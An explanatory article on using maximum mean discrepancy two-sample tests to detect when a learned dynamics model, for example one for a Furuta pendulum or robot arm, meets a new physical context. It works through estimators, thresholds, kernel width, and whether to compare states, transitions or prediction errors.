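# Detecting a new context for a learned dynamics model with distribution-discrepancy tests

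## Why a learned dynamics model needs a test for new contexts

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a physical system from its current state and the control input. Engineers have long derived such functions from the laws of mechanics, but a learned dynamics model comes from data. A computer records transitions as the system runs, each consisting of a state, the input applied in it and the state that followed. A regression method, now usually a neural network, then fits a function f so that f(x(k), u(k)) is close to x(k+1). *Learning More With Less* (2025) sets up the problem this way for robots that move about and handle objects at the same time. Some models predict a single next state, and others predict a probability distribution over next states. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces learned dynamics models from Dyna, an early scheme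 that combined learning, planning and acting through one learned model, to PlaNet and Dreamer, which learn their dynamics from camera images.

A controller uses the model to compare actions before it applies any of them. In model predictive control, a program proposes many sequences of inputs, runs each through the model for a limited number of steps, and scores the predicted trajectories. It then applies the first input of the best sequence and repeats the process from the new state. *IMPASTO* (2026), a paper on a robot that paints in oils, names the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control as the most common ways to sample those sequences. A program can also use the model offline to compute a fixed control policy. *Model-Based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning for in-hand manipulation* (2025) describes both uses and notes that both need a very accurate model.

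A learned dynamics model f must be accurate because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If f is wrong by at most ε in one step, and stretches the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step, the error after H steps can reach ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)). For an unstable system, L is above one. With L = 1.05 and H = 40, the bound is about 121ε.

A pendulum makes the difficulty concrete. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, worked with a Furuta pendulum: a motor turns a horizontal arm, a pole swings freely at the arm's end, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. The state x(k) holds the angle and angular velocity of both arm and pole, and u(k) is the input to the motor. The pole may carry one of two weights at its tip, or none. The dynamics are then

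x(k+1) = z(x(k), u(k), c),

where c is the context, a condition outside the state that changes how the system responds. Here c stands for the weight, and nothing in the four measured numbers gives it away at a single moment. (Baumann and Schön tuned a feedback gain directly and fitted no dynamics model, but an unobserved c causes the same trouble in both cases.)

The learned f does not take c as an argument. If all the training data came from the bare pole, f approximates z for the bare pole, and the data do not constrain what f returns for a heavy one. Pooling data from all three conditions does not solve the problem, because a least-squares fit then approaches the average next state over the contexts, weighted by how often each occurred at that state and input. This average may be wrong for all three conditions.

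The size of the error depends on the system. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, simulated a seven-joint arm that carried a 4.8 cm wide cube along a figure-eight while the cube's mass rose from 0.1 to 4 kg. The training payloads went up to only 2 kg. One network had no input for context, and even though it was built on the equations of mechanics, its average error in the cube's position rose from 6.96 cm within the trained range to 25.78 cm above it, in predictions that reached only 300 milliseconds ahead. The error of Lee and colleagues' own model, which infers a context from the last twelve control steps, rose from 4.93 to 6.76 cm, but another model with an inferred context did nearly as badly as the one without (8.75 to 21.41 cm). These results come from one simulated arm, and the networks differ in size by a factor of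 several hundred, so the rise in each model's error is better evidence than the ranking of the models.

The change can also be abrupt. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated examples in which a robot arm grasped an unknown payload while its joint friction changed. On one of the two arms, the motor strength changed too. One-step prediction errors jumped to 4.3 times their previous value on one arm and 31.8 times on the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that predicts from the current state alone cannot detect that anything has changed.

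Letting the model adapt is often enough. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that adapts quickly also follows passing disturbances, while one that adapts slowly retains outdated dynamics. Some decisions, such as whether a stored controller is safe to run now or whether today's data belong with last week's, also require a yes-or-no answer. A test provides that answer with a stated error rate, which adaptation does not. In a simulated comparison of 1,000 iterations, Baumann and Schön counted 55 failures when the learning algorithm ignored the weight and none when it identified the weight first.

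### Three events that look alike

Distribution shift, in the loose sense, means that the reference data (recorded in known conditions) and the deployment data (from current operation) come from different distributions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found the term in use for several different mismatches and proposed to sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. For a detector on the pendulum, three cases matter. Written as probabilities, to leave room for random disturbance, one transition has the distribution

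p(x, u, x′) = p(x, u) · p(x′ | x, u, c),

and the computer records sensor readings of x and x′, never the states themselves.

Adding a weight to the pole changes the second factor, how the machine responds to a given input in a given state. This creates a new context, so a model of the bare pole no longer describes the machine.

If the weight stays the same but an engineer raises the feedback gain, or switches the task from balancing the pendulum to swinging it up from hanging, the dynamics z do not change. Only p(x, u) changes, because the controller now visits different states. The model may predict badly in those states because its training data included few of them, but the remedy is more data for the same model. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a problem of data coverage, not as evidence that the environment changed.

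If an angle sensor slips by two degrees, the recorded numbers change, but z still produces the same motion from a given state and input. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, write a measurement as g(x) + ξ, where g is the sensor and ξ is its noise, and warn that a test may infer two different systems when only the sensor or the noise differs. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust control policies, also lists friction, gravity and wind under one kind of shift and sensor noise, bias and missing feedback under another.

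The separation is clean in theory but not in the recorded data. Adding a weight to the pole changes p(x, u) as well as the response, because a heavier pole sways differently under the same controller. A slipped sensor gives the controller wrong angles, so the controller actually drives the pendulum into different states. A detector that compares only the visited states can therefore raise the same alarm in all three cases. In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) describe this as a limitation of some existing methods, which report a mismatch when the inputs are distributed differently even if the responses to them coincide. Wibowo and colleagues leave to future research the general task of identifying from interaction data which component changed.

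A knock against the pole also disturbs the response, but only for a few steps, so it does not justify storing a new model.

### What a two-sample test decides

A two-sample test starts with two sets of data points and the null hypothesis that both came from the same distribution. For reference data from P and deployment data from Q, the null hypothesis is P = Q. The test then computes a single number, the statistic, from the two samples, and this number tends to be larger the more the samples differ. A simple statistic is the difference between the two samples' averages, but it would not detect a weight that makes the pole wobble more widely around the same mean angle. This is one reason to prefer the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that compares whole distributions using average similarities within and between the samples.

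Two finite samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so an empirical distance such as the MMD is above zero even when nothing has changed. The test therefore signals a difference only when the distance exceeds a threshold. Solowjow and colleagues write this threshold as κ(n, α), because it depends on the number of data points n and a significance level α that the user chooses. The level α is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, the probability that the test signals a difference when there is none (a type I error). The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Failing to detect one is a type II error.

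An example with invented numbers shows how sample size, threshold, false alarm rate and power are related. Suppose the statistic is the difference in the pole's average speed between two samples of 100 independent readings, where single readings have a standard deviation of 1 rad/s. A false alarm rate of 5% then puts the threshold at about 0.28 rad/s. If a weight shifts the true average by 0.2 rad/s, the test detects this change about 29% of the time, which is its power. With 400 readings per sample, the threshold falls to about 0.14 rad/s and the power rises to about 81%. Lowering the threshold at a fixed sample size would also raise the power, but it would cause more false alarms.

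Failing to reject does not show that the distributions are equal. With 100 readings, the test in the example misses the weight about seven times in ten. More data make a difference of known size easier to detect, but no sample size is enough for every possible difference. If a context alters the response in one step out of a million, a sample of a few hundred points will nearly always miss it, and any larger sample can miss a still rarer effect in the same way. Baumann and Schön also point out that a test of this kind can reject "same context" at a chosen level but is not guaranteed to detect a different one, whatever distance it uses. They get a guarantee by defining two conditions as different contexts only if they differ by more than a fixed margin. Missed changes are a problem for a controller that carries on with its current model whenever the detector reports no change.

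The significance level α limits how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. It is not the probability that a particular alarm is wrong, although Solowjow and colleagues phrase their result as concluding, with probability 1 − α, that the distributions differ. If the weight changes before one run in a hundred, and the test has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, then 10,000 runs produce on average 80 true alarms and 495 false ones.

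These calculations are valid only if the data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they come from one distribution and carry no information about one another. Data from a moving machine normally violate this assumption, because the pole's angle now is very nearly its angle a few milliseconds ago. If neighbouring readings are so similar that all 100 estimate the average no better than ten independent ones would, the threshold of 0.28 is far too low, and the false alarm rate is about 54% instead of 5%. The data can also fail to be identically distributed, for instance while the pendulum is still settling after a start. Solowjow and colleagues exclude such transients by assumption.

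### The steps of a detector

Baumann and Schön's procedure for the pendulum shows the order in which a detector of this type works.

1. **Choose the data.** The designer decides what to compare (visited states, whole transitions, or responses from the same state) and which stretch of operation to take it from. Baumann and Schön do not rely on whatever the pendulum happens to be doing. They run a controller known to be safe and add a chirp, an input whose frequency sweeps over a range, so that every record comes from the same controller under the same excitation. This takes a change of controller out of the comparison; a change in the sensors stays in.

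2. **Thin them.** The detector keeps only samples separated by a time shift a*, long enough that one retained sample carries almost no information about the next. For the pendulum this meant every 50th sample. Thinning brings the data closer to the i.i.d. assumption and throws most of them away.

3. **Compute the statistic.** The detector calculates the MMD between the thinned deployment data and the thinned reference data of each context stored so far.

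4. **Compare it with the threshold.** The designer fixes the threshold beforehand, from the number of retained samples and the false alarm rate that the application can bear. Adjusting it after a look at the statistic would void that rate.

5. **Act.** If the statistic for some stored context lies below the threshold, the controller goes on with the policy for that context, subject to the caveat that a match is only a failure to reject. If every stored context gives a value above it, the detector declares a new one and stores the data under a new label, and learning for it begins from a cautious policy that is safe under every weight.

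## The maximum mean discrepancy test and its threshold

A weight that makes the pole wobble more widely leaves the average angle where it was, but it raises the average of the squared angle. A comparison of averages would therefore find the change, provided the designer had thought of squaring the readings first. The maximum mean discrepancy replaces that foresight with a search over a whole set F of functions. It is the largest difference in averages that any function in the set can produce:

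MMD(P, Q) = sup over f in F of [ E f(x) − E f(y) ].

Here x is drawn from P and y from Q, E is the expected value, and "sup" is the least upper bound, which for practical purposes is the maximum.

The usefulness of this number depends on F. If F held every function with values between −1 and 1, then for any two samples with no point in common, some function in F would equal 1 on all the reference points and −1 on all the deployment points. The samples would look as different as possible even when nothing had changed. If F holds too few functions, the test misses real differences. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses a set between these extremes, built from a kernel.

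### From a maximum to three averages

A kernel k(x, y) scores how similar two data points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2γ²) ),

which equals 1 for identical points and is close to zero for points several widths γ apart. Weighted sums of such bumps, f(t) = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, t), form a space of functions. The size of a function in it, its norm, follows from ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). A function that changes steeply between neighbouring points needs large weights of opposite sign, so its norm is large. Together with their limits, these functions make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of k. The set F is its unit ball, all functions with a norm of at most one, and this limit on the norm rules out the function that merely memorises which point belongs to which sample.

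The space has a property that removes the search. The value of f at x equals an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. Averaging both sides over P gives E f(x) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P(t) = E k(x, t) is the mean embedding of P, the average bump that P produces. The difference in averages is then ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among functions of norm one, this is largest when f points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, and the maximum is the length of that vector. So MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and multiplying out the square gives

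MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x′ and y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third is the average similarity between them.

Gretton and colleagues call the maximising function the witness function. It is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t), so it is positive where the reference data are denser and negative where the deployment data are. An engineer can plot it over the pole's angle and speed to see in which states the two runs differ, which the MMD value alone does not show.

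Whether an MMD of zero implies P = Q depends on the kernel. With k(x, y) = xy, the MMD is the absolute difference between the two means. A polynomial kernel of degree two is also sensitive to the variance, but it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how heavy their tails are. A characteristic kernel gives different distributions different mean embeddings, so the MMD is zero if and only if P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every width. This property applies to the exact distributions and does not determine how large the MMD will be for a given change, which affects whether a test can detect the change from finite samples.

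### The two estimators

A detector has m reference points x₁, …, x_m and n deployment points y₁, …, y_n, and it replaces each expected value by an average over pairs. The biased estimator averages over all pairs, including each point with itself:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

A point is perfectly similar to itself, so the self-comparisons inflate the two within-sample averages. If P = Q and m = n, MMD²_b with a Gaussian kernel averages 2(1 − E k(x, x′))/m instead of zero. The unbiased estimator MMD²_u leaves out the pairs with i = j in the first two sums and divides those sums by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1). Its average is the true MMD², but it can be negative.

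Take {0, 1} as the reference sample, {2, 3} as the deployment sample, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Points at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have similarities of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Within each sample the average over all four ordered pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. Between the samples the distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2, with an average similarity of 0.222. The result is

MMD²_b = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 1.16,

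and the MMD itself is about 1.08. Without the self-comparisons each within-sample average falls to 0.607, and MMD²_u is about 0.77. If the deployment sample had been {0, 1} as well, the biased estimator would have given exactly zero and the unbiased one about −0.39.

Both estimators need a kernel value for every pair, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of points. This hardly matters for a thinned record, since two samples of 50 points have only 10,000 ordered pairs. Two samples of 2,500 have 25 million, and storing all their kernel values in double precision takes about 200 megabytes. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimator that runs in linear time with a fixed amount of memory, which suits a stream of sensor data. It uses each point only once, in consecutive groups of two reference and two deployment points. Its variance is higher, so it needs more data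 to reach the same power. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, address the memory problem differently. They train a neural network briefly, in one pass over the data, to output high values on one sample and low values on the other. The trained network approximates the witness function of an MMD whose kernel follows from the network's design and starting weights, and a program can evaluate it on new points without revisiting the old ones.

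### The value for two normal distributions

When both distributions are normal, the three averages have a closed form, which makes it possible to work out how large an MMD a given change produces. Let P have mean μ_a and variance σ_a², and let Q have mean μ_b and variance σ_b². The difference x − y of independent draws is then normal with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance σ_a² + σ_b². For a normal variable D with mean δ and variance s²,

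E exp( −D²/(2γ²) ) = γ/√(γ² + s²) · exp( −δ²/(2(γ² + s²)) ).

For x − x′ the mean is zero and the variance 2σ_a², and the same holds for y − y′ with σ_b. Inserting these into the formula for the squared MMD gives

MMD² = γ/√(γ² + 2σ_a²) + γ/√(γ² + 2σ_b²) − 2γ/√(γ² + σ_a² + σ_b²) · exp( −(μ_a − μ_b)² / (2(γ² + σ_a² + σ_b²)) ).

If the data have several independent coordinates, each of the three averages is a product of such factors, one per coordinate.

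Baumann and Schön print a different formula in an appendix, which appears to contain sign errors. Its exponents are positive, and the cross term uses the sum of the means instead of their difference. The two within-sample terms depend on the means, although shifting a whole sample doesn't change the distances inside it. For two identical normal distributions with a nonzero mean, the formula gives a negative value, which is impossible for a squared distance. The left-hand side also lacks the square. When both means are zero, the only remaining discrepancies are the missing square and a constant factor from a normalised kernel. Baumann and Schön apply the formula to the angular velocity of a balanced pole, whose mean is close to zero, so the numerical error in their example is probably small, but the formula would give meaningless results for a pole angle with an offset.

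Suppose the pole's speeds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 rad/s, both with and without the weight that shifts their average by 0.2 rad/s. With γ = 1, the correct formula gives a squared MMD of (2/√3)(1 − exp(−0.04/6)) ≈ 0.0077, so the MMD is about 0.088. The threshold must be below this MMD for the test to have much chance of detecting the weight.

### Three ways to set the threshold

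Gretton and colleagues offer two distribution-free thresholds, so called because they hold for any P whatsoever. The first concerns the MMD, not its square, and uses the biased estimator. For a kernel with values between 0 and K and m points in each sample, the test reports a difference if

MMD_b ≥ √(2K/m) · ( 1 + √(2 ln(1/α)) ).

The proof first bounds the expected value of MMD_b, which is at most √(2K/m) if nothing has changed. It then bounds how often MMD_b is far above that expected value. Replacing a single data point changes MMD_b by at most an amount proportional to 1/m, so this second bound follows from McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions with this property.

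The second threshold concerns the squared MMD and uses the unbiased estimator. Here the test reports a difference if

MMD²_u ≥ (4K/√m) · √( ln(1/α) ).

The next table shows both for K = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%. For comparison, its last two rows give approximate thresholds that would produce that rate when the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the kernel has width 1.

| Threshold | 50 points per sample | 2,500 points per sample |
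|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free, for MMD_b | 0.69 | 0.098 |
| The same, squared, for MMD²_b | 0.48 | 0.0095 |
| Distribution-free, for MMD²_u | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Normal data, for MMD²_b | 0.048 | 0.00095 |
| Normal data, for MMD²_u | 0.031 | 0.00061 |

With K = 1 the squared MMD can never exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if each sample sits on a single point and the two points are far apart. Thresholds of 0.48 and 0.98 on the squared MMD at 50 points are therefore so high that the test can detect only large changes. For normal data the first threshold is ten times higher than necessary, and lowering it to the value that would have sufficed takes ten times as many points. The second is about 30 times too high at 50 points and more than 200 times too high at 2,500. A user who asks for one false alarm in twenty gets far fewer than one in a million, and the test loses power as a result. The weight's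 MMD of 0.088 is below the first threshold even at 2,500 points, where the test would detect the weight about one time in four. Comparing two plain averages detected the same weight 81% of the time with 400 readings per sample.

Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that both bounds are conservative, because they must hold for the worst possible distribution. With fewer than 12 points per sample, a test using the first bound can never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, because its threshold exceeds √2, the largest value the MMD can take.

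The MMD is easily confused with its square, and the confusion can change the test's result. Solowjow and colleagues compare the squared biased estimate with "the threshold of the kernel two-sample test" but do not write the threshold out, so anyone who implements their test with the first bound has to square that bound. Baumann and Schön give the threshold as 2√(2K/r)(1 + √(2 ln(2/δ))) for r retained points and an error level δ. This has the form of a bound on the MMD, but they apply it to the squared MMD. Multiplying the kernel by 100 therefore multiplies the test statistic by 100 but the threshold only by 10, so the result depends on an arbitrary scale factor. With K = 1, the test is still safe against false alarms but has little power. For example, thinning a record of 2,500 samples to every 50th leaves 50 points, and at δ = 5% the threshold is then about 1.49. Comparing twenty-five copies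 each of 0 and 1 with twenty-five copies each of 2 and 3 gives a squared MMD of only 1.16, so the test would count them as the same context.

The second method works out how the statistic actually varies when P = Q. For equal samples and large m, the distribution of m·MMD²_u approaches that of

2 Σ λ_l (g_l² − 1),

where the g_l are independent standard normal variables. The weights λ_l are the eigenvalues of the kernel after centring, that is, after subtraction of the mean embedding, and they measure how strongly the data vary along each of the directions that the kernel distinguishes. For the normal data in the table, the largest are about 0.24 and 0.13. The 95% point of this sum, divided by m, is the threshold in the last row. With such a threshold and 400 points, the test detects the 0.2 rad/s weight roughly 70% of the time, not far behind the comparison of averages, which is the best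 tool for exactly this change and blind to most others.

The λ_l depend on P, which is unknown. Gretton and colleagues list several approximations: estimating the eigenvalues from the data, fitting a gamma distribution, or fitting a Pearson curve, a flexible family of distributions, to the first four moments of the statistic. The fourth moment takes so much computation that they use a lower bound on it instead. These are all large-sample approximations, so none guarantees the stated false alarm rate at 50 points. Gretton and colleagues nevertheless find that tests of this type perform better in practice than those based on the bounds.

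The third method, permutation, does not require the unknown distribution. The program pools the two samples, shuffles the labels "reference" and "deployment" at random, and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this, say, 199 times. If both samples came from one distribution, the true labelling is equivalent to a random shuffle, so the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 values. Reporting a difference only when the observed value is among the ten highest therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This guarantee holds exactly at every sample size, for any kernel and any statistic. The program computes the kernel values only once, because shuffling changes only which sums they go into.

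The four points in the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} can be split into two pairs in three ways. The squared MMD is 1.16 for the actual split, 0.57 for {0, 3} against {1, 2}, and 0.22 for {0, 2} against {1, 3}. The actual split has the largest value, but if both samples came from the same distribution, this would happen by chance one time in three. A permutation test at the 5% level therefore cannot reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, however far apart the two pairs are.

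The threshold is now usually set by permutation. Cheng and Xie derive a theoretical threshold for their network-based statistic, but they note that it may not be optimal and use permutation in practice. Permutation requires the data points to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it fails for raw sensor data, in which neighbouring points depend on each other.

### Kernel width and dimension

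The choice of kernel affects the power of a permutation test but not its false alarm rate. With a Gaussian kernel of width γ, the squared MMD is proportional to the integrated squared difference between the two probability densities after both are blurred by a Gaussian of width γ/√2. Too large a γ hides fine differences between the densities, while too small a γ makes the kernel nearly zero for any two distinct points, so every pair of samples looks equally different.

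The best width depends on the change to be detected, as two changes in the pole's speed show. In one, the mean moves from 0 to 0.2 rad/s, and in the other, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.3 rad/s. The table gives the true squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its unbiased estimate when nothing has changed, for 400 points per sample. Larger values mean more power.

| Change | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
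|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.3 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

A very wide kernel makes the test nearly a comparison of averages, so it is the best of the three for detecting the shift in the mean and the worst for detecting the wobble. It is still characteristic, so with unlimited data the test would detect both.

Most users set the width γ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. Gretton and colleagues adopt this median heuristic, and Baumann and Schön follow them. For the speeds in the example it gives about 0.95, a reasonable compromise. Gretton and colleagues stress that the heuristic is a rule of thumb. They also note that choosing a kernel from the tested data violates the assumptions behind their thresholds, although they saw no practical effect. A permutation test avoids this problem because shuffling the labels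 leaves the pooled sample and its median unchanged. The heuristic's more serious weakness is that the largest movements in the data determine the width. If the pole swings through a wide arc and a loose bearing adds a small tremor, the swing sets the width and the kernel smooths out the tremor.

Units matter for the same reason. If one coordinate is an angle in radians and another is a speed with a hundred times the numerical spread, the distance between two points depends almost entirely on their speeds. Designers usually rescale the coordinates to have equal spread before computing distances.

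The test also loses power as coordinates are added. Suppose d coordinates are independent and normal with equal spread, and the kernel width is near the median distance between points. When d is large, almost all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart, so their similarities are all near 0.61, and a change in one coordinate alters them only slightly. The ratio in the table falls roughly as 1/√d, so finding a small shift in one of 100 sensor channels takes nearly five times as many points as finding it in one of four. Cheng and Xie cite the limited expressiveness of a Gaussian kernel that treats all directions alike, and the amount of data it needs, as obstacles in applications such as images.

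High dimension is not always harmful. When a change affects every coordinate, its effects add up and the ratio rises with d. Gretton and colleagues report good results on data with far more dimensions than samples, and in one of their artificial examples with normal data, performance improved as the dimension grew. On a seven-joint arm, a heavier load may well disturb all the joints at once, while a worn bearing may affect only one.

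### Tests that learn or combine kernels

The best kernel depends on a change that is not known in advance, so much recent work uses the data to choose the kernel. Trying many kernels on the same data and reporting the largest result leads to false alarms. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) sorts adaptive tests by how they separate choosing the kernel from setting the threshold.

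The most common solution is to split the sample, choose a kernel with high power on one part, and run the test on the other. Choosing the kernel may involve training a neural network to transform the data first. Because the kernel is chosen without using the held-out points, the false alarm rate stays valid. *DUAL* (2025) extends this approach to several kernels, starting from a distinct set and adjusting them together with a gradient method. Its objective rewards kernels that separate the two training samples, and penalises those whose values fluctuate strongly, or fluctuate together, when there is no difference. With a single kernel, this objective reduces to the square of a signal-to-noise ratio like the one in the table above. Penalising joint fluctuation pushes the kernels to detect different kinds of change, so one may respond to a shift and another to a tremor.

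Splitting the data between training and testing leaves fewer points for the test, and thinned records are already small. Of 50 retained points, 25 might go to training, which is too few for a network to learn much. *DUAL* accepts the smaller test sample, arguing that better kernels can more than make up for it. This is plausible for large data sets but doubtful here.

Other tests use the whole sample. Some run one test for each kernel in a fixed collection and calibrate the thresholds jointly, so that the chance of any false alarm stays at α. Others select the kernel using the same data they test and correct the threshold for that selection. A third option is to learn the representation from auxiliary data. A robot laboratory often has recordings from several known loads, which it can use before deployment to find a kernel that separates loads well. All the deployment data then remain available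 for the test. However, a kernel tuned to differences in weight may respond poorly to a change in friction.

*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) avoids splitting the sample and still gets a threshold that does not depend on the data distribution P. Earlier tests did this with large-deviation bounds, by averaging the MMD over separate blocks of data, or by constructing the statistic on one half of the sample and evaluating it on the other. In experiments, the new test performed about as well as one that splits the sample.

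Choosing the kernel well may not be enough. Recent theory shows that tests based on the plain MMD are minimax suboptimal, meaning that in the worst case over a class of possible changes, other tests can detect smaller differences from the same number of points. This is because directions in which the data vary strongly, those with large λ_l, dominate the MMD. A difference in a direction with little variation contributes little, even if it is large relative to that variation. *Normalised* versions of the statistic divide by the variation in each direction. According to *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026), they have been more powerful in experiments. They also take more computation than the MMD, because they need a decomposition of the data's covariance and, in practice, data splitting to find the threshold.

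### Other distances

The MMD belongs to a family of distances that maximise a difference in averages over some set of functions. Three of its relatives can be compared on the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3}. The energy distance, 2E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|, has the same structure as the squared MMD, with distances in place of similarities. It equals 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3 here if the averages include self-comparisons. It has no width to choose, which is convenient, but it also can't be tuned to focus on small scales, and the distribution-free bounds above apply to it only if the distance between points is bounded. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to match the other, here 2. It is in physical units, but its estimates converge slowly in high dimension. With four coordinates, halving the error can take about sixteen times the data.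 The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Here it reaches its maximum of 1 because every reference point lies below every deployment point. In one dimension its threshold is the same for all continuous distributions. With several coordinates, a detector can test each one separately and divide α among the tests, but it then misses changes that affect only how the coordinates move together, such as a new phase lag between arm and pole.

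The designer can also train a classifier on half the data to tell reference points from deployment points, then check on the other half whether it beats guessing. Gretton and colleagues point out that any classifier whose error obeys suitable convergence bounds yields a discrepancy measure of this kind, and that the MMD corresponds to a classifier with a linear loss. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* includes classifier tests built on random forests. These can pick out the few relevant coordinates among many, which a Gaussian kernel cannot, but they need enough data to train on. For 50 points in four dimensions, few tests are simpler than the MMD with permutation, which gives an exact false alarm rate if the points are exchangeable.

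### Why no test can guarantee detection

Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test, whatever distance it uses, is sure to find every difference between two distributions from a sample of fixed size.

Suppose that a test compares m points from P with m points from Q, and that P is a continuous distribution. Draw m² points from P, and let Q be the distribution that picks one of them uniformly at random. Q is very different from P because it puts all its probability on a finite list of values that has probability zero under P. But if m points drawn from Q contain no repeats, they are m independent draws from P, and no test can distinguish them from a sample drawn directly from P.

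The probability of no repetition is the product of (1 − i/m²) for i from 0 to m − 1, which decreases towards e^(−1/2), about 0.61, as m grows. (Gretton and colleagues give a lower bound of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, which is slightly too high once m reaches 9, but the argument does not depend on it.) A test with a false alarm rate of 5% rejects at most 5% of the time when no value repeats. Even if it always rejected when a value repeated, its power averaged over such lists could be at most 0.61 × 0.05 + 0.39, or about 42%. With a list of 100m² points instead of m², repetitions are much rarer and the limit drops to about 5.5%.

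No physical context looks like a list of stored values, so the construction is no reason to distrust the test on a pendulum. But it does show that detection cannot be guaranteed without assumptions, and the designer has to assume something like Baumann and Schön's fixed margin between contexts. Gretton and colleagues' bound on the estimation error also holds when P and Q differ, so with such a margin it gives a sample size large enough to detect the change with a stated probability.

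## What to compare: states, transitions or responses from the same state

A margin between contexts helps a detector only if it appears in the data that the test compares, and a one-dimensional system shows how it can fail to appear. Let

x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k),

where w(k) is process noise, a random disturbance that enters the dynamics. It is normal, independent from step to step, and has variance 1 − a². If x(k) has variance 1, then x(k+1) has variance a² + (1 − a²) = 1, whatever the value of a. The stationary distribution, which the states keep once the effect of the start has faded, is therefore the standard normal N(0, 1) both for a = 0.5 and for a = 0.9. The motion is very different, though. With a = 0.5 a displacement shrinks by half in one step on average, and with a = 0.9 this takes between six and seven steps.

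A test on visited states cannot detect this change. The two distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero for every kernel, and the test raises an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate, however much data it receives. Solowjow and colleagues take equality of the two stationary distributions as their null hypothesis, so their test is correct not to raise an alarm here. But a controller whose model fits a = 0.5 needs a test that detects the change.

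Pairs of successive states distinguish the two systems. The pair (x(k), x(k+1)) is jointly normal with correlation a, so the systems differ in how closely the second state follows the first. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the squared MMD between the two distributions of pairs is 0.016. For 400 independent pairs per sample, this is eight to nine times the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when nothing has changed, so the test would hardly ever miss the difference. The program must form the pairs before it thins the record. If it first keeps every 50th state and then pairs neighbours, the correlation for a = 0.9 falls to 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, and the pairs no longer distinguish the systems.

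The exact cancellation in this example is artificial, but feedback often produces near-cancellations. A good position controller holds an arm at the same angles under a light or a heavy load by supplying more torque for the heavy one. The load then changes the inputs but barely affects the states, so a transition should include the input.

### A new controller on the same machine

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Take

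x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + w(k),

now with noise of variance 1. With u = 0 the stationary variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.3. With the feedback u = −0.4x, the system follows x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + w(k), and the variance falls to 1/(1 − 0.25), about 1.3. The machine is the same in both cases, and a model that returns 0.9x + u is right in both. But the squared MMD between the two distributions of states is 0.091, and 50 independent readings from each run are usually enough to set off the alarm.

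Comparing whole transitions (x, u, x′) does not help, because their distribution contains the factor p(x, u), which the controller determines. The table gives the exact squared MMD in both examples for a kernel of width 1. Its last row uses a third choice of data, discussed later, which is the errors of a model that is exact for the reference system (a = 0.5 in the first example).

| Data compared | Dynamics change, a = 0.5 to 0.9 | Controller changes, dynamics do not |
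|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | 0.091 |
| Whole transitions | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| Prediction errors | 0.019 | 0 |

The largest values in the table come from the machine that did not change. No threshold on states or transitions can separate the two columns, and collecting more data only makes it more certain that the test will wrongly attribute the discrepancy to a change in the machine.

It makes sense to compare whole transitions when the controller, the sensors and the noise are the same in both records and the system has settled, because only the dynamics can then account for a difference. Baumann and Schön deliberately create these conditions with a fixed controller and a chirp, but a robot that changes tasks several times an hour does not meet them.

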